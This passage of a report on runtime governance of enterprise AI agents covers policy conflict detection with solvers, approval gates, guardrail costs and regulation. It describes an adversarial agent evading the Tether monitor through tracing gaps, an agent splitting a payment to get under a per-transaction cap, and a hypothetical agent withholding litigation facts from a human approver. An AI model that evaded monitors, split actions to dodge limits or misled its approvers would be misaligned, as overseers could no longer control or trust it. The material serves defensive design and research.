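Sending such a report for every denial would give the owners too many messages to read. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, address a similar problem in a conflict-detection tool by leaving out conflicts that a precedence rule already settles. That makes sense when a specific permission overrides a general refusal, because nothing remains to be done. It would be a mistake for Rules B and C, because precedence settles the payment but leaves the duty unresolved. The company could instead report each pair of conflicting rules once, with a running count, and send an immediate alert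 only when a deadline is close.

The two owners can then decide what to change. The fraud team could add the exception for confirmed accounts, if it hasn't already. Procurement could reword Rule B to require payment on the day the account is confirmed, which would remove the conflict even when nobody answers the phone. Until one of them acts, the agent will face the same conflict whenever a critical supplier changes its bank.

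## How policy conflicts are found before deployment

Rules B and C conflicted from the day the company adopted the later of the two, but the conflict delayed a payment only when a critical supplier changed its bank. Static analysis checks a set of policies for faults before any agent runs under them, so it can find such a conflict while there is still time to ask the owners of both rules what they intended.

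### Searching for a conflicting request

Testing the rules on sample payments reveals a conflict only if someone thinks of the right sample. A solver treats every field of the request as an unknown instead. Given a permit P and a prohibition F, it searches for a request q that satisfies both:

$$\exists q:\; P(q) \land F(q)$$

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do this check by combining logic with rules about numbers, text and sets. If a request can trigger both policy rules, the solver returns a concrete example that the two rules treat differently. Otherwise, it proves that no request can trigger both.

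For calls to `send_payment`, with Rule B again written as a permit, the two rules become:

$$B(q) = \text{critical}(q), \qquad C(q) = \text{days}(q) < 30$$

The solver searches for a case in which a critical supplier's bank details changed fewer than 30 days ago. The $18,400 payment is one such case, because the supplier's details changed six days ago. The solver might also return a change from minus five days ago, because the rules don't exclude negative numbers. The company can prevent this by requiring the number of days to be at least 0.

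Suppose the fraud team adds its exception for accounts that the supplier has confirmed. Rule C now forbids a payment only if days < 30 and the account is unconfirmed. The search still succeeds, because a critical supplier may have a new account that nobody has confirmed yet. The conflict disappears only when procurement also changes Rule B:

$$B'(q) = \text{critical}(q) \land \bigl(\text{days}(q) \ge 30 \lor \text{confirmed}(q)\bigr)$$

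$$C'(q) = \text{days}(q) < 30 \land \lnot\,\text{confirmed}(q)$$

Any request that satisfies C′ has recent bank details and an unconfirmed account. The recent bank details rule out the first alternative in B′, and the unconfirmed account rules out the second, so no request can satisfy both rules, whatever the supplier or date.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how this works for Cedar. A compiler translates the policies into formulas, the solver searches for a solution, and another component turns any solution into an ordinary request that a policy author can read. Torlak proved in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, that these analyses neither miss a violation nor report a false one. The proof assumes that the solver is correct and that the company's data are well formed.

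Torlak ran the analyses on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. A typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. The largest application has only 15 policies, so a large company's policy set could take much longer.

### Telling a mistake from an exception

Most overlaps between permits and prohibitions are deliberate. The company's Cedar policies include a general permit for the payment tool, and Rule C forbids some of the payments that permit allows. This is the normal way to write an exception, so a conflict checker that reported every overlap would flag almost every prohibition.

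The tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* therefore reports a narrower fault, a prohibition that cancels a permit completely. To find one, the solver searches for a request that the permit covers and the prohibition does not:

$$\exists q:\; P(q) \land \lnot F(q)$$

If there is no solution, the permit has no effect. This search would find a refund permit that a broader prohibition makes useless. It would not flag Rules B and C, because Rule B still permits payments to critical suppliers with older bank details. Their conflict is partial and has the same logical form as an intended exception.

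A company can still search for partial conflicts. Torlak verified five analyses, one of which checks whether two policy sets ever allow the same request. The company could rewrite Rule C as a permit and use this analysis to compare it with Rule B. People who know the business then have to decide which overlaps are mistakes. If they record their decisions, the next search can leave out the overlaps they accepted.

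Comparing a new version of the policies with the old one can also expose unintended overlaps. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets users see their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this policy into three shorter ones, the last of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The developer fixes this by moving the condition about private photos into the permit for public photos, where it does not affect owners. The tool then proves that the revised set is equivalent to the original policy.

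An edit can also loosen a policy that it seems to tighten. In another example from AWS, a policy permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the exclusion so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the comparison marks the new policy as more permissive.

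### Validation in AgentCore

Security and compliance teams can write AgentCore's policies without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service can check each policy before it takes effect, and AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two kinds of check.

The schema check always runs. It compares the policy with the tools and parameters that the company's gateways offer, and it rejects a permit for a tool that doesn't exist. The semantic check runs only if the author selects the mode `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`. It analyses the new policy together with all the policies already in the same policy engine and looks for three faults:

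- An overly permissive policy allows too much. For example, a condition that an order must contain either at least 100 items or fewer than 100 excludes nothing.
- An overly restrictive policy blocks too much, such as every request for some action.
- An ineffective policy changes nothing. A permit that requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier can never apply.

In this mode, AgentCore rejects a policy if it finds any fault. The other mode, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, skips the semantic check, so neither mode lets an author accept one finding and still enforce the rest. This could be awkward in an emergency. If the fraud team wanted to stop all payments during an investigation, the strict mode would probably reject the new policy as overly restrictive. It might also reject the general permit for `send_payment` if the company added that permit before the prohibitions that limit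 it.

Rules B and C would probably pass, because each still affects some payments and neither blocks or allows all of them. The strict mode helps catch badly written policies, but policies that pass it can still conflict.

### Tasks that no agent can complete

A search over single requests misses conflicts that involve the steps an agent must take first. AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, makes some permissions depend on others and forbids certain combinations. It includes an analyser for these conflicts.

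The analyser compares every pair of permissions. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibited. It found no way for an agent to have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at once. It also found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because its prerequisite and exclusion rules conflicted. Such a conflict arises, for example, when an agent must hold one permission to get another but may not hold both.

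The same thing could happen to the accounts-payable agent, which must match an invoice to an order before it pays. Suppose the company separates duties by adding a rule that no agent may both change orders and make payments. If someone classifies matching as a change to the order, the agent can never pay anything, even though each rule is reasonable and none forbids payment outright.

AgentCap's language also converts a ban on combining three groups of permissions into bans on every pair. A policy author who wants to stop an agent from reading customer data, opening outside files and sending email all in one session would also stop it from doing any two of these.

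A policy author can catch the consequences by listing the permissions that each legitimate task needs, and the analyser checks whether an agent can hold them all at once. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found and corrected a similar mistake in their banking policy. The corrected version has 11 permissions, which form 55 pairs. Nine of the pairs are prohibited, and all six listed tasks are possible. The language's designers made this kind of mistake in both of their own policies, which suggests that other authors will make it too.

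The analyser can't check a task that nobody listed. It also can't check whether the policy author was right to trust a source. For example, if the policy marks the text of supplier invoices as trusted, the analyser treats that text as trusted.

### Rules that start as prose

Most company rules are written for people and have to be translated before a solver can check them. AgentCore can use a language model to turn plain English into Cedar policies. The schema check and the solver then test the policies, and their findings guide corrections. AWS says this makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

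*NOMOS* reports figures for its method of compiling written policies into gates. Its software splits a policy into clauses, and a language model, gemma-4-26B, makes five attempts at turning each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code then compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, and a vote removes candidates that appear in too few of the five attempts. These checks don't need a solver, because they only compare sets of names.

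The code found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer:

| Defect | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
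| The rule covers every tool, and the code can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |

The retailer's policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the login, until the user had logged in. An agent under this rule could never use any of its tools. The code removed the login tools from the rule and kept the rest.

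After the code merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates depended on missing arguments, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

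NOMOS looks for blocked prerequisites one rule at a time, so it would miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs. It also can't check a clause that the model skipped. The model produced candidates from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections in the retailer's.

A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of the original. A telecom policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. NOMOS detected this by replaying recorded runs of an agent that had worked without the rules. In the successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A company could replay last quarter's payments to test its own rules, although a rule that refuses many of them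 may be correct if the old payments broke the policy.

A less obvious error remained. The airline doesn't let basic-economy passengers change flights but does let them change cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. The hand-written rules used for comparison contained the same mistake, so the comparison didn't reveal it.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method with the same weakness to check translations. Language models translate a manual twice, once into a list of checks on the agent's actions and once into a model of the whole procedure. A solver then searches for sequences of actions, up to a fixed length, that satisfy one version but violate the other. In one example, a hardware manual requires staff to take a monitor from the warehouse if it is in stock. If the checks allowed an agent to order a new one anyway and the model of the procedure did not, the solver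 would find a sequence in which the agent does so.

Anand and colleagues do not assume that either version is correct, so a difference shows only that at least one needs repair. If both versions misread the manual in the same way, the solver finds no difference. The researchers built the system to create tests for agents, but a company could use the same method to check translated policies.

### Proving a property for every sequence

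MANTRA searches only sequences up to a fixed length, so it could miss a violation that takes more steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties for sequences of any length. The paper's system, from Google DeepMind, controls agents that run commands on a computer. It labels each file public, internal, sensitive or secret, and tracks the highest label of the data the agent has read.

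In the main example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the policy should allow only the first. When the agent copies the inventory, Tether gives the report the inventory's label, so the policy blocks the second upload.

Tether translates every command into one or more of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy or upload. Each has a fixed effect on the labels, which makes a proof by induction possible. To show that the agent never reaches a bad state, the proof has to establish two facts:

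$$\lnot\,\text{bad}(S_0)$$

$$\lnot\,\text{bad}(S) \land \Pi(S,a) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; \lnot\,\text{bad}(\delta(S,a))$$

Here S₀ is the starting state, Π is the policy, and δ gives the state after action a. The first line means that the agent starts in a safe state, and the second means that an allowed action can't take it from a safe state to a bad one. Together they ensure that no sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state, because each action starts from the safe state that the previous one left.

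Suppose a bad state is one in which the agent has read secret data. Only two of the 11 actions, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, change the label on what the agent knows. The policy allows these two actions only for data labelled sensitive or lower, so no sequence of allowed actions can give the agent secret data.

A language model writes the proofs and Lean checks them, so a faulty proof is rejected. If the model can't find a proof, it searches for a sequence that breaks the property, but it may not find one. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine.

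The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The translation into abstract actions captures everything relevant that a command does.
- The operating system, the software that traces commands, the network proxy and Lean all work correctly.
- The starting labels are right. If nobody marks the inventory as sensitive, the agent can upload it without violating any of the proved properties.

The translation failed in early versions. Sistla and colleagues had an adversarial agent try to get around Tether, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired gaps in the tracing. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Changing the policy would not have closed these gaps, because the monitor was receiving an incomplete record of what the commands did.

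In replays of recorded coding work, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace, but it also blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. These results exclude work that used databases or background programs, and attacks that depend on the meaning of a text. Sistla and colleagues had also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so a company adopting Tether might see more errors.

The same kind of proof could show that an agent never overpays an invoice. If the policy allows a payment only when the amount already paid plus the new amount does not exceed the invoice total, induction shows that no sequence of payments can exceed the total. Tether tracks labels rather than running totals, so a company would have to build this itself.

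### Faults that a clean result can hide

The solver checks only requests that contain the data the rules need. If the lookup for the age of the bank details fails and leaves that field missing, the company's Cedar version of Rule C produces an error. Under Cedar's decision rule, as Torlak defines it, a prohibition blocks a request only if its condition is true, and an error does not count as true. The general permit would then let the payment through. Rule A has the same weakness if the approval field is missing.

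The gateway can prevent this by refusing incomplete requests before it evaluates them. The author can also reverse the test, so that Rule C forbids the payment unless the records show that the details are old enough:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__send_payment",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has days_since_bank_change &&
  context.days_since_bank_change >= 30
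};
```

Cedar's solver checks one request at a time, so rules about an agent's history need a different analysis. The solver can't show whether an agent that reads customer records may later email them to an outsider, unless trusted software adds the relevant history to each request. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can express rules about earlier tool calls, but Sistla and colleagues report that it does not offer proofs about whole sequences of calls.

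A solver also can't find a conflict with a rule it isn't given. AgentCore compares the policies in one policy engine, so it would miss a treasury rule that exists only in the payment platform's settings. Finding conflicts between business platforms therefore takes separate work.

Even a complete and consistent set of policies can be wrong. If the fraud team typed 3 days instead of 30, the solver would find no new contradiction. Deleting Rule C would resolve its conflict with Rule B and remove the protection against fraud. To catch such mistakes, the company has to state separately what the policies must achieve and search for a request that violates it:

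$$\exists q:\; \text{allowed}(q) \land \text{amount}(q) > 10{,}000 \land \lnot\,\text{approved}(q)$$

Any solution the search finds is a large payment that the policies would allow without the budget owner's approval. The company can repeat the search after every policy edit and write a similar search for recently changed bank details. Someone other than the author of Rule C should write the second search, because a person who wrongly thinks the limit is 3 days would probably make the same mistake in both the rule and the search.

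## What limits the three controls in a large organisation

Even a correct set of policies depends on the other two controls. The purpose tag determines which policies apply to a payment, and the combining rule turns their results into a decision, which may be to ask a person. That person's answer changes the facts used in the next decision, so an error at one step carries over into later steps.

Suppose the company in the invoice example applies Rule B, same-day payment for critical suppliers, only to invoices with a matching order. The company sends payments tagged "no matching order" to a person. If the order records are a day behind, INV-7718 gets the wrong tag. Rule B then doesn't apply, and the payment waits in a queue that nobody treats as urgent, even though the decision point has applied every policy correctly.

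An approval affects later payments too, because the $18,400 comes out of a budget that other payments share.

### One action traced through a combined system

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) follows an ordinary action through a design with these dependencies. One policy engine makes every decision, and the company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data systems carry the decisions out. Together, the engine and these systems make up the five planes. The engine can allow, deny, pause, postpone or undo an action, send it to a person, rewrite its arguments, or reduce the agent's permissions.

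In the example, a user asks an agent to summarise a quarterly report. The agent plans to fetch the report from the finance workspace, summarise it and save the summary in the user's private drafts folder. The engine checks the work at seven points:

1. **Plan.** A policy says that an agent which reads finance documents and writes to a folder must not write to an externally shared folder in the same session. This plan uses only the private folder, so the engine allows it.
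2. **Search.** The data system limits the search to finance documents that the user may read.
3. **Choice of tool.** The engine allows the document reader but removes the agent's permission to write to outside destinations for the rest of the session.
4. **Arguments.** The engine rewrites the request so that certain personal details reach the agent only as substitute values.
5. **Execution.** The engine saves a checkpoint, and the call goes to the document store.
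6. **Result.** The engine checks the returned report before the agent uses it.
7. **Record.** The engine seals a signed record of the decisions and the policies behind them.

Tallam writes the third step as a subtraction:

$$K_a = K_u \setminus \{\text{write-external}\}$$

Here K_u is the set of permissions the user gave the agent, and K_a is the set the agent keeps. The first step approved a plan, but the agent might change it after reading the report, perhaps because of an injected instruction. Removing the permission means the rule still holds if that happens.

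It also blocks some legitimate work. If the user next asks the agent to put the finished summary in a folder shared with outside auditors, the agent can't do it. Nobody approves anything in Tallam's trace, so the trace doesn't show what would happen if someone approved the request. The company would have to decide whether an approval restores the permission for one file or for the whole session. One file is safer, because an approval for the session would also let the agent share the full report.

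The rule also has a gap because it applies only to a single session. If a second session copies the summary from the drafts folder to a shared folder, the rule as described would not stop it, because that session has not read anything in the finance workspace. The company would need labels that stay with the data, like those in Tether.

Tallam also warns that an approval rule naming one action, such as sending external email, misses other ways to get the same result. Tallam proposes requiring approval whenever an action needs a certain permission, whichever tool the agent uses. The gateway can request approval based on the permission and still use the hash to bind that approval to one exact payment.

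Tallam tested the policy engine on synthetic workflows but not with a live agent, so the trace illustrates the design but is not evidence that it works in a company.

### What stricter settings cost

Each added control can stop legitimate work along with misuse. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured both effects for five settings, each adding to the one before. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls from tasks such as editing files and running software builds. They made about 20% of the eligible calls unsafe or invalid, and in some runs they also simulated faults such as timeouts. Each setting had 45 runs.

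| Setting | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed | Calls made per call needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.8 |
| Checks on the format of arguments | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 1.7 |
| Approval for risky calls, and removal of secrets from outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4 |

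Lists of permitted tools blocked nothing, probably because the unsafe calls used listed tools with harmful arguments, such as a file path outside the project. Limits on arguments produced most of the safety improvement, but completed runs fell from 16 to 6 out of 45. Both changes were statistically significant.

The last setting reduced completed runs from 6 to 3 and blocked somewhat more misuse, but neither difference was significant. It also provides very little evidence about approval, because Sigdel and Baral simulated the approver and the average of 0.022 requests per run amounts to one request in 45 runs. They advise companies to use approval gates only for high-risk operations because the gates reduce task success, but a single request could explain at most one of the three lost runs.

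The experiment used no language model, so it may exaggerate how much strict rules reduce completion. A replayed script can't try another way to finish after a refusal, whereas Reddy and colleagues' airline agents received a reason and could try again. The injected misuse and faults also kept completion low even without any controls. The direction of the results is therefore more useful to a company than their size.

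### Harm from calls that each pass

A company could accept these drawbacks and still miss some failures, because a series of acceptable calls can add up to an unacceptable result. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a hypothetical example in which a company caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and each transfer passes the check.

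None of the three controls would necessarily stop this, because each transfer has the right purpose, none is large enough to need approval, and no two rules conflict. An agent could also arrive at the same approach without an attacker, by trying again after a refusal.

According to Forrester, some vendors of process software tie the work to the invoice number and allow only one payment process for each invoice. This prevents the split without any knowledge of the agent's plan. It would not catch five invoices of $1,000 for a single purchase, and it could block legitimate instalments. A running total for each supplier would catch the five invoices but might delay ordinary business with a large supplier. The company has to decide what the cap is for. Five separately checked invoices may be acceptable if the cap is meant to limit the damage from one mistaken payment, but not if it is meant to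 limit spending.

In another of Forrester's examples, a company has a rule that it may contact a customer only once a day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, write to the same customer on the same day. Each agent stays within the limit because its messages are counted separately. The decision point can enforce the rule only if all five agents share one count.

Approval can fail in a similar way. In a third example, an agent asks a procurement manager to approve a supplier and mentions its low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but leaves out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager's decision is reasonable given the facts shown. A gateway can reduce this risk by filling in the approval screen from company records, but only with facts that somebody thought to require. Forrester believes current products do not solve such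 cases.

### A loss spread across four platforms

In a large company, the facts needed to recognise a bad result may also be spread across different systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a global technology company with agents on four business platforms. The Salesforce agent handled sales, the Oracle agent posted the revenue, the SAP agent bought outside services needed to deliver what the company had sold, and the Workday agent updated commissions.

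Each agent had permissions only on its own platform and passed every access review. Nine months later, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the sales commission exceeded the profit left after paying for outside services. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the consultancy PwC, don't name the company or say whether the case is real, so it is best read as an illustration. PwC also has a commercial interest in the problem because it advises companies on such controls.

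In a hypothetical example, a $100,000 deal has expected costs of $80,000 and a $12,000 commission, which leaves the company a profit of $8,000. If the SAP agent then buys $10,000 of extra services, the company loses $2,000.

A search for conflicts within each platform's policies would find nothing, and a search across all four might also fail, because no policy in the story forbids a commission larger than the profit. The company first has to write that rule. The decision point for commissions then needs the revenue from Oracle and the costs from SAP, linked by a shared deal number. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers of this kind and checking separation of duties across the whole chain of agents.

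The controls can also fail when they run before the figures are complete. In the paper's account, the Oracle agent posted revenue before the outside costs were fully visible. A check on the day of the sale would have used incomplete costs and allowed the commission, and a human approver looking at the same figures would probably have agreed. To prevent this, the company would have to hold the commission until someone confirms that the costs are final.

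### Agents from other companies

The company in PwC's example could change its own rules and handoffs, but it may not be able to see the plan or stop the individual actions of an agent that another firm built and runs. Forrester points out that a buyer of such an agent has only the vendor's claims about how it behaves.

If an outside vendor ran the accounts-payable agent, the company would still control its own payment system, which could refuse every request that didn't come through the company's gateway. Rules A and C would therefore work as before. The purpose tag would be less reliable, because the gateway could derive a purpose from the clerk's request only if the vendor passed that request on, and because the company couldn't check whether the vendor had changed the agent since registering it. Emails sent from the vendor's platform would bypass the gateway.

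The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests asking such vendors for features including narrow credentials, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access. If a vendor can't supply these, the company should consider another product, build its own agent or limit the agent's access to sensitive data.

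Some platforms go further by writing the plan themselves and giving the outside agent only approved steps to carry out. Forrester objects that this removes the ability the company bought the agent for.

Responsibility can also become unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns oversight of a chain of agents to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between them. This is straightforward when the company operates that layer itself. If the vendor operates it, the vendor becomes responsible for overseeing payments under its customer's rules. The contract then has to specify who puts a doubtful payment on hold and who is responsible for it.

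### Old purposes and rules without owners

A purpose tree describes the company's work at the time someone drew it. Suppose the company starts paying deposits to suppliers before they ship. The tree has no purpose for deposits, so the agent must either stop or declare the nearest match, "matched to an order". Staff will notice if payments stop, but they are less likely to notice deposits paid under the wrong tag, which can bypass rules meant for goods that have already arrived.

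A purpose can also outlast the work it was created for. A company might add "supplier data migration" for a month so that an agent can change thousands of records. If nobody removes it, a hijacked agent could declare it a year later. Kaptein and colleagues' engine requires a new registration when the agent's definition changes, but not when the company's work changes. Each purpose therefore needs an owner and an expiry date. The gateway can help by reporting purposes that no agent has used recently or that lead to many refusals.

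IMDA recommends clear triggers for reviewing changes, because a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. It also advises companies to train approvers to spot agents that rely on outdated policies. Approvers can do this only if they know the current policy.

Rules need owners too, and one rule may need several. The fraud team wrote Rule C, but the rule relies on the supplier-records team to confirm accounts and on engineers to maintain the lookup that gives the age of the bank details. If the engineers renamed that field without telling the fraud team, the first Cedar version of Rule C would stop blocking payments. The company should therefore name an owner for each rule and for each piece of data it uses.

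In IMDA's example division of work, senior leaders decide what agents may do and how to escalate problems, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams set basic safeguards, and users report faults. No team has the specific job of settling a disagreement between two departments' rules. Procurement and the fraud team could each defend their own rule while the supplier waits, so the company should name someone with authority over both.

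### Approval queues at scale

People can't review everything that a large number of agents do. The *Singapore Consensus* says that approving each action is impossible in long and complex chains, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

Suppose a company's agents make 40,000 tool calls a day and 1% of them need approval. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of about 33 seconds per request with the most effective screen. At that speed, reading the company's 400 requests would take about 3.7 hours. If 5% of calls needed approval, reading would take more than 18 hours, or over two working days for one person. Telephone calls, like the one about the supplier's new account, would take extra time.

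When approval requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the backlog grows until requests start to expire. The company can then add approvers, send fewer actions for approval, or ask approvers to hurry, which makes tired people miss more.

The *Singapore Consensus* favours relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. A clean record supports this less strongly than it may seem. If an agent has made n payments without an error, the highest error rate p still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

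$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 payments without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten bad payments a month for a company that makes 1,000. The calculation also assumes that future payments resemble past ones. A new model or a new kind of attack breaks that assumption, so the company should require approval again after a major change to the agent. It makes sense to relax approval first for actions that are easy to undo.

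One of IMDA's case studies describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reduces repeated approval requests without making every permission unlimited. By default, the agent may read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command can last for a whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. The safety of this approach depends on how well the software recognises suspicious commands, and the case study gives no detection rate.

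### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. People must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, but it does not require a person to approve every action. A stop button cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through, so an approval gate is a practical way to let someone override the agent in time. The article requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

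These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The regulation also set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Most high-risk systems in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

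An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that only pays supplier invoices probably would not. A large company may run both through the same gateway, so it has to record which legal requirements apply to each agent.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. This gap is serious for approval gates because the company that deploys an agent often decides what the approver sees and how many requests arrive.

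Singapore's framework is more specific about agents but is voluntary. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the government launched it on 22 January 2026, and organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The current version dates from May and was updated in June. It recommends human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It says the system should deny an action by default if approvers are unreachable or if the action is new and no approval policy covers it. It also recommends that companies audit their approvers, with measures much like those Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

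### How many companies use these controls

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (April 2026) reported that 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI. CIO Dive reported on a June survey by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. These figures don't show how many firms can stop an agent's action before it takes effect.

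*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic survey of people who build agents, gives some evidence on human oversight. Of 60 deployed agents, 68% took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. An intervention may be just the user's next instruction, so these figures do not measure how often agents stop for approval. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and recruited mainly through professional networks, and the paper warns against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Newer agents may also work for longer without interruption.

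In October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* reported how software practitioners supervise their agents. About 31% review changes step by step, 52% check the result after the agent finishes, and 51% set limits beforehand. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some practitioners use more than one method.

Surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the results need more caution. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on governance, found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions need human approval. The sample was large, at more than 3,200 senior leaders according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness*, but "mature" is open to interpretation.

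The State of AI reports a less bleak result from the audit firm Schellman. Among organisations testing or using agents, 52% had defined requirements for human oversight and escalation, and 54% had assigned clear roles and accountability. However, an organisation can define a requirement without having a gateway that enforces it.

Approval can also be common but uninformed. In a survey of 505 senior executives by HFS Research and Altimetrik, a technology services company, 53% named human involvement as their main way of governing AI, but only 18% could question the reasoning behind what they approved. Access to an agent's stated reasoning would not fully solve this because that reasoning may not faithfully explain the agent's actions, as IMDA warns.

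None of these figures measures the use of purpose tags or conflict detection. The closest data come from a survey of technical decision makers by the investment firm Georgian, in which 75% reported using approval gates but only 29% reported using policy-as-code. Policy-as-code means writing rules in a form that software can enforce, which a solver also needs.
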